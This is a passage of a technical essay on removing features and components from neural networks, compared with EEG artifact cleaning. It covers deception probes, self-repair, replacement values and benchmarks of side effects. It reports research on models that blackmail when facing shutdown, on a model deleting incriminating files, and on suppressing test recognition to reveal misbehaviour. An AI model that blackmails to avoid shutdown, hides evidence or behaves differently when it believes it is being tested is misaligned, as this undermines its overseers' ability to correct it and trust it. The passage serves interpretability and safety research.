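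$$\Delta_{\text{probe}} = -f\,(w\cdot d), \qquad \Delta_{\text{output}} \approx -f\,(g\cdot d).$$

A feature that points along $w$ but is almost perpendicular to $g$ affects the probe but hardly changes the output. A feature that is rarely active affects neither the probe nor the output, whatever its direction.

Tiwari and colleagues measured both effects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Their probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 where 0.5 is guessing. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE twice, first by how well each lined up with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. The team then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

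| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe and strongly active | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the activation's length, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped.

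The features in the top row complicate the lesson, because they moved both the probe and the answers the most. Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them using both the probe and how active each feature was. A probe can therefore help to find causes, but the features it weights most heavily are not necessarily the ones the model relies on. With 54 features from both rankings, 27% of answers flipped, compared with 6% for 54 features that ranked high only for the probe. The gap was smaller on statements that had played no part in choosing the features, where the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

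Projecting out the probe's entire direction flipped only 18.1% of answers, even though a probe could read the truth from that direction almost perfectly. Removal also didn't make the model honest. Removing the 16 features high in both rankings flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model, but they are a good reason to test a feature by removing it before calling it the source of a behaviour.

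### Behaviour spread over many features

Even a feature that influences a behaviour may contribute only a little to it. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. Sharma picked eight SAE features with a recognisable subject, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

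Suppressing a feature throughout the image lowered the correct family's logit (the raw score the classifier uses to choose) by an average of 0.098 and never changed the classifier's answer. Even suppressing a feature whose 50 strongest patches all showed Boeing 747s lowered the logit by only 0.237. Blurring the picture around the patch instead lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of the answers, while blurring a random area of the same size changed 4.5%.

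Later layers could not have compensated here, because only an averaging step and the final classifier come after the edit. More likely, the classifier combines many cues, and suppressing a feature weakens only one of them, while blurring an area weakens all the cues there. Sharma did not test this directly by suppressing groups of features, and the eight hand-picked features may not represent the other 8,184.

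Removing more features doesn't always change the behaviour more. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features high in both rankings, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% when all 126 were removed. The lowest-ranked of these features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled part of the effect. The result also depends on the choice of SAE. Hoang and colleagues almost disabled a task by removing nine features from one SAE, but removing five selected features from another left accuracy at 95.7%, barely below the 98.3% for random features.

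Some behaviours are much more concentrated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they replaced the values of one or two neurons with the values those neurons take on the opposite version of the statement, for example one that names the wrong city. This cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

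### How later layers make up for a loss

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits for the next token from the final total. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a layer contributes directly to the chosen token's logit. If nothing else changed, removing the layer would lower the logit by that amount.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer often lowers the logit, the model's score for an answer, by much less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They gave a version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, 1,209 prompts that asked it to complete a fact. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, the kind that moves information between tokens, with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and other layers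 that normally push the leading answer's logit down did so less strongly. This compensation by later parts of a network is called self-repair. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text after removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They measured it as

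$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose above its original level. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain self-repair.

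Part of self-repair happens without any response from other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final total by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so whatever is left is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this could account for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

### Backups that wake up or counterweights that let go

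*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example. GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the correct name. Removing all three reduced the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs shrank the gap by a further 0.57, which confirms that they were compensating for the removed heads. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

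The response depended on which heads were missing. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads. These removals did similar damage but did not trigger the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found that compensation in an image model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues think that some parts of the intact network constantly counteract a signal and stop when it is removed, so no dormant part needs to become active.

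To test this, they varied the strength of the signal in the main neurons instead of deleting it. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, a neuron keeps its normal value. At −1 it takes its value on the opposite version of the statement, and at 0 it sits halfway between the two. If a backup switched on after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of a later part $r$ mostly follows a straight line,

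$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

A part with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Suppose the main neuron contributes $3\lambda$ to the right answer and a counterweight contributes $0.5 - 1.5\lambda$.

| | Main neuron | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal intact ($\lambda = 1$) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal removed ($\lambda = 0$) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The main neuron's contribution falls by 3, but the total falls by only 1.5. The counterweight followed the same rule throughout, even though half of the loss seems to have been repaired.

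Across the four models, the main neurons could influence 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, though they used different models and a different task.

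Evidence from other studies fits the counterweight account fairly well. Gong's backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads, so they were not entirely dormant, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar gradual response in Pythia-410M, another small language model, when ten heads were removed one at a time. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But their main results come from true-or-false judgements at a single token, so it is unclear how far the rule extends to longer answers.

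On this account, a developer could look for counterweights before removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues found that couplings tended to be stronger when the later part reads along the direction in which the main neuron writes, and anyone with the weights can check that alignment. The developer could then remove the counterweights too, at the risk of damaging other abilities that depend on them. Even a thorough edit may not last, since Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted features stay suppressed.

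### What to put in place of the removed part

A badly chosen replacement value causes its own damage. In EEG the choice is easy because zero means no voltage from the eye. But a neuron may never be at zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can give later layers an activation unlike any they received in training.

The dose scale shows how far off zero can be. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two versions of a statement, and $\Delta$ is its value on the opposite version minus its value on the current one, then replacing the neuron's value with $v$ gives a dose of

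$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 6 on the false version, so $m$ is 8. Suppose also that its average activation over a large set of statements is 7.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true version | Dose on the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the pair (8) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over many statements (7) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value from another statement (9) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
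| Zero | −4 | 4 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes the signal. Setting it to zero reverses the signal on the true version and makes it four times as strong on the false one, which pushes the model towards "false" in both cases. A researcher who saw the true answers flip might conclude that the neuron had been essential, when the extreme value was partly responsible.

The average is usually safer, but it can fail too. If the neuron took the values 8.2 and 7.8 on the two versions, the same average of 7 would give doses of −5 and 5. Resampling replaces the neuron's value with its value on another input, which guarantees a value that occurs in practice. But that value may not fit the rest of the activation, and the result depends on which input the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between draws and averaged over 15 of them.

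Setting a component's output to zero can also exaggerate self-repair through rescaling. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The network enlarged the remaining signal on all of these tokens when the head's output was set to zero, compared with 91% of them when it was resampled. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token.

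In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[L(\text{network with the part fixed at } a)\bigr].$$

Here $L$ is the loss. Any remaining harm is more likely to come from the missing information than from a strange replacement value. The constant is the same for every input, though, so it may suit some inputs badly.

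Setting an SAE feature to zero is easier to justify, because zero is already its most common value. That reason does not apply to the strongly negative values that researchers use to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from a model.

### Deleting sentences from written reasoning

A developer can also delete a suspect step from a model's written reasoning, but the model may write it again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a blackmail test like the one Claude Opus 4.6 faced, in which the model is about to be shut down.

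Researchers collected 20 reasoning traces from each of four open-weight models, all ending in blackmail. For each sentence in a trace, they cut the text just before it and let the model continue from there 100 times. To measure how persistent the sentence's content was, they searched each continuation for a sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they cut the text again at that point and resampled, counting the rounds until no similar sentence appeared.

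Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared most easily, after about one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove.

Macar and colleagues measured a sentence's effect by comparing the model's final actions with and without it, using only continuations in which the sentence's content never reappeared. For self-preservation sentences, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes was 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Planning sentences had a clearly larger effect.

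When Macar and colleagues included continuations where the deleted idea came back, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important, because a model that rewrites a deleted plan ends up doing much the same thing as before. A single deletion can therefore make an essential step look unimportant, just as self-repair can hide the importance of an attention head.

The results suggest that deleting talk of survival would do little to prevent blackmail in this test. They don't show that self-preservation plays no part, since a model could act on a motive it never writes down. Macar and colleagues make this point and call their result suggestive.

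They also tried adding sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by raising an ethical doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Resampled sentences, which the model itself had produced at that point in the text, worked much better and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as if nothing had changed after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. As with activations, a replacement that the model would not have produced itself can give a misleading result. On mathematics problems, however, the pattern reversed, and the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones.

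Sometimes the behaviour doesn't come from a single sentence that can be deleted. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Removing the hint after the model had started reasoning would leave much of that bias in place.

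## How the damage done by removal is measured

A removal that stops the unwanted behaviour may still break something else. Finding out what it broke is difficult in both fields, for different reasons.

### Why researchers cannot simply check the answer

Bailey and colleagues point out that no real EEG recording comes with a known true signal to compare the cleaned version against. Simulated recordings do, but it is unclear how closely they resemble real ones. Occasionally an experiment provides part of this missing reference. Bailey and colleagues detect leftover muscle activity by measuring how steeply a signal's power falls with frequency. Their cut-off comes from a 2016 study by Fitzgibbon and colleagues, which recorded people whose scalp muscles a drug had paralysed. None of those recordings crossed the cut-off, so a recording that does probably contains muscle activity.

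A neural network is easier to check in one respect, because a developer can run the original and edited versions on the same input and see exactly what changed. But nobody has a list of the network's useful computations, so the developer doesn't know which of the countless possible inputs to try, or which changes count as damage. If the edited model gives a vaguer answer about how viruses spread, someone has to decide whether that was the purpose of the edit or a side effect.

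### Three measures and their counterparts

Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, and those used in EEG have fairly close equivalents for networks.

| Measure | EEG | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Residue: what remains of the target | Blink amplitude ratio | Accuracy on the material the model should have forgotten |
| Distortion: what changed where the target was absent | Error on blink-free stretches | Change in outputs on inputs where the suspect feature is silent |
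| Task performance | Difference between experimental conditions, or decoding accuracy | Score on a general benchmark |

A blink ratio below 1 suggests that the cleaning removed too much. Bailey and colleagues' targeted method scored 0.944 on the word-pair data, so it may have removed some brain signal during blinks.

For distortion, they compare the average blink-free response before cleaning, $x(t)$, with the response after cleaning, $x'(t)$, over $T$ time points:

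$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(x'(t)-x(t)\bigr)^2}.$$

A natural counterpart for a language model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions before and after the edit, $p$ and $p'$, over $N$ inputs $z_i$ that do not contain the target:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid z_i)\,\|\,p'(\cdot\mid z_i)\bigr).$$

An accuracy score can hide changes that an edit makes to a model's answers. Suppose an edit makes a model fail 40 questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answer 40 others it used to fail. Its accuracy stays the same, although 80 answers have changed.

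The measured damage depends on the choice of test inputs. If a developer ablates an SAE feature and keeps the SAE error, the output cannot change on inputs where the feature is inactive, because the edit subtracts nothing. A test that uses only those inputs will measure zero damage, even if the edit badly damages the output when the feature activates on something harmless. A fairer test uses inputs that a person has judged to be free of the target, whether or not the feature is active on them.

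### Why task performance misleads on its own

EEG researchers often judge a cleaning method by whether it produces a larger difference between two conditions that are known to differ. Bailey and colleagues show that this test is unreliable, because losing brain signal enlarged the difference in one of their datasets and shrank it in the other.

Their comparison of methods measured effect size on a scale from 0 to 100%. The Go/No-go difference was 32.1% in blink-free trials with the eye components left in. Independent vector analysis, a relative of ICA, raised it to 41.5%, the largest effect of any method, but also had the largest error on Go trials. A researcher who chose the method with the largest effect would therefore have chosen one of the most distorting. Another method produced an effect of 34.5%, close to the uncleaned value, but its error was almost as large as that of removing whole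 components, so even a plausible effect size can come from a distorted signal.

In a network, the average score on a broad benchmark can hide a large loss in one subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If an edit reduced accuracy in one of them from 60% to the guessing rate of 25% without affecting the others, the average across subjects would fall by only 0.6 points. The benchmark may also not test the damaged ability at all. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5%, but attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded more often.

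An overall success rate can hide losses too. The robots that Lee and colleagues retrained succeeded more often overall but failed in some cases they had handled correctly before.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, propose a score that covers both the intended effect of a removal and its side effects. They call it targeted probe perturbation. One version uses short biographies of people in five professions, such as accountants and dentists, and works as follows:

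1. Train one probe per profession to recognise it from the model's activations.
2. For each profession $i$, find the SAE features that contribute most to its probe.
3. Set those features to zero, keeping the SAE error, and measure the accuracy of all five probes again.

Let $A_j$ be the original accuracy of the probe for profession $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the removal of the features for profession $i$. The score is

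$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, although it treats high scores as good. If removing the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, and the same pattern holds for the other professions, the score is 0.23.

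A single score that subtracts the other probes' drop in accuracy from the intended probe's drop can't distinguish a weak removal with few side effects from a strong one with many. A removal that lowers the intended probe's accuracy by 5 points and leaves the others unchanged scores 0.05, and so does one that lowers the intended probe's accuracy by 30 points and the others' by 25.

The score also provides little information about the model's behaviour. Computing it takes little compute because it needs only stored activations, but the model's later layers never run on the edited activations. The score therefore misses self-repair and any damage that appears in those layers. In one check, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised network scored higher than those trained on the fully trained network. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fault in the measure, because the probes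 for the random network were less accurate to begin with.

### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench and found more serious problems. The six included targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal. This last test starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, for example because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. It then measures how much removing the gender features corrects the classifier.

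Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. When 50 features were removed, targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. If two SAEs were tested once each, their scores would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the average score itself, for the difference to be reliably distinguished from variation between seeds.

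Chanin also tracked both tests' scores during SAE training. With 500 features removed, the scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The last check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin had the ground truth that is missing for real networks. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and measured their true quality by how well their directions matched the real features and how well they activated at the right times. The table shows the rank correlation between the test scores and each measure of true quality. A good test's scores should have a clearly positive correlation with at least one measure.

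| Features removed | Probe perturbation: directions | Probe perturbation: activity | Correlation removal: directions | Correlation removal: activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Targeted probe perturbation looks better when many features are removed, but its scores in that setting tracked SAE quality even more closely on features that the SAEs were too small to learn (0.75 and 0.71). The test was therefore evidently measuring something other than how well an SAE isolates what it has learned. Spurious correlation removal looks reasonable at 10 features, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

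This weakens Liu and Han's evidence that ICA components allow more selective removal than SAE features, because that evidence comes from targeted probe perturbation. The audit didn't include ICA, so it doesn't show that SAE features are more selective. ICA also did well at recognising concepts from a few components. The most reliable test in the audit was a 113-dataset version of this task, but the task doesn't measure how selectively a concept can be removed.

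The audit did not cover SAEBench's unlearning test. This test sets a pass mark for side effects, using the same 99% rule as Muhamed and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods. Unlike a single difference, this approach keeps residue and distortion separate, which is an advantage, but it counts any loss of less than 1% as no loss.

### What a discovery score says about removal

Before measuring the damage, a developer has to choose which features to remove, usually by scoring how closely each feature's activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

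In one of their examples, two coordinates of an activation always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. Raising the first coordinate by 1 does nothing to the output, even though a probe that reads this coordinate predicts the output perfectly and implies that the output will also rise by 1. Running the model on more ordinary text could not reveal this error, because the two coordinates differ only when someone intervenes.

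The model's gradient supplies the missing information. For an edit that changes the activation $h$ by $\Delta(h)$, the expected change in the output $F$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\bigr].$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with probes on four language models. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the probes.

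The probes' figure looks worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens. Missing these features is a weakness of such probes, but it doesn't mean they usually predict the wrong direction of change.

The gradient has limits too. It predicted the effects well when Guo and colleagues steered along a feature's direction by as much as the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength it was badly off for most features. A large negative clamp could well be that strong. Where the gradient is reliable, a developer could also calculate it for answers worth keeping, and so roughly forecast the damage before removing anything.

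### Benchmarks of steering side effects

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how far the effects of steering spread. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. They steered each behaviour they could reliably change, using five strengths and 96 prompts that ranged from coding to borderline harmful requests. A separate model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

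Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Most of the variation followed one pattern, with answers becoming either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer.

The effects were often lopsided. In one model, steering towards thoroughness led to more expressions of uncertainty in the answers, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made the answers less thorough. A common safety check measures the angle between two steering directions. It can't predict this difference because the angle is the same both ways, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through later layers. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether major side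 effects would raise or lower a behaviour in 68–78% of cases.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. It measured damage by averaging eleven scores, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, bias and refusals. Any activation steering method that made the models express the concept more strongly than a written prompt did also caused more damage. In the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the eleven other scores by an average of 12% of their range. That average could reflect modest losses on every score or large losses on a few, and the ranking of methods did change from score to score.

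They chose each method's strength using English prompts, then tested that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for three of the methods on the smaller model. Both scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
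| Learned direction with adjustable strength | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The last method builds its direction the same way as many of the vectors that suppress test recognition. It worked as well in the other languages as in English, but the model's answers strayed from the question more than twice as much. A developer who tested only in English would have underestimated that damage by more than half.

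Neither benchmark tests ablation, which usually makes a smaller change than steering, so these figures may overstate the harm from removing a feature.

### What to compare a removal with

Any edit changes a network somewhat, so a researcher needs a control to show that the effect comes from the part removed. The simplest control is a random direction of the same length, but its effect is easy to exceed. In a space of 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 Small's, the cosine between a random direction and any given feature is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so the edit barely changes that feature. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. A larger effect than this control's shows that a direction has some role in the network, but doesn't show that its label is correct.

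Yang and colleagues used a stricter control. They shuffled the labels on their training examples before computing the direction, so the control direction came from real activations but had no connection to the concept.

The natural control for removing a feature is to remove another real feature that is active about as often and as strongly. Hoang and colleagues compared their selected features with 20 such random sets. If the selected features were no different from the others, they would still do more damage than all 20 sets by chance about once in 21 tries, so fewer control sets would be weak evidence. The dictionary may also need a control. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on several tests, including one that edits the model's behaviour.

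None of these controls accounts for lost ability. The random features in Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the strength of the suppressed ones, but they may have done less damage to the model's reasoning.

A better control would do as much damage as the edit being tested. Suppose that suppressing test recognition lowers a model's score on difficult reasoning problems from 80% to 76% and raises misbehaviour from 0% to 9%. The developer would strengthen several unrelated directions until each also lowered the reasoning score to 76%. If misbehaviour stayed near 0% under all of them, lost ability would be an unlikely explanation for the original rise. If misbehaviour rose to 9% under most of them, the original result would provide little evidence about the effect of test recognition.

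Two edits can lower a reasoning test score by the same number of points and still damage different abilities, so it is hard to decide when their damage is equal. In the scenario where Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files, it skipped its usual discussion of whether to delete them, and a set of mathematics problems would not reveal that loss. The developer would have to match the damage on tasks that need the same kind of deliberation.

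Damage can also hide misbehaviour, because a model that reasons less well may be unable to plan sabotage. If suppression works only at strengths that noticeably weaken the model, the developer is testing a weaker model than the one they want to release. Equal-damage controls can reveal this problem but cannot fix it.

### Which studies measured distortion

Studies of removal differ in what they tested where the target was absent.

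| Study | What it measured where the target was absent |
|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Error on blink-free trials |
| Tou and colleagues, on muscle activity | Error in clean stretches, with a known true signal |
| Zhang and colleagues, on blinks | Nothing directly |
| Muhamed and colleagues, on hazardous biology | Accuracy on four other subjects |
| Lee and colleagues, on robots | Share of earlier successes repeated |
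| Shilov and colleagues, on training with masks | Average loss on neighbouring subjects and general knowledge |

Some EEG studies, including those by Delorme, Kang and colleagues, and Zhang and Luck, report only task performance. Their finding that cleaning rarely helps is useful to anyone with the same task, but it doesn't show that the cleaning left the brain signal intact. A decoder's score can stay the same when cleaning removes some brain signal along with some noise.

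Among the network studies, Muhamed and colleagues' measure is better than an ordinary accuracy score because their choice of questions kept new correct answers from offsetting lost ones. However, the measure did not cover ordinary biology.

Shilov and colleagues did test subjects close to the one they removed, and found most of the damage there.
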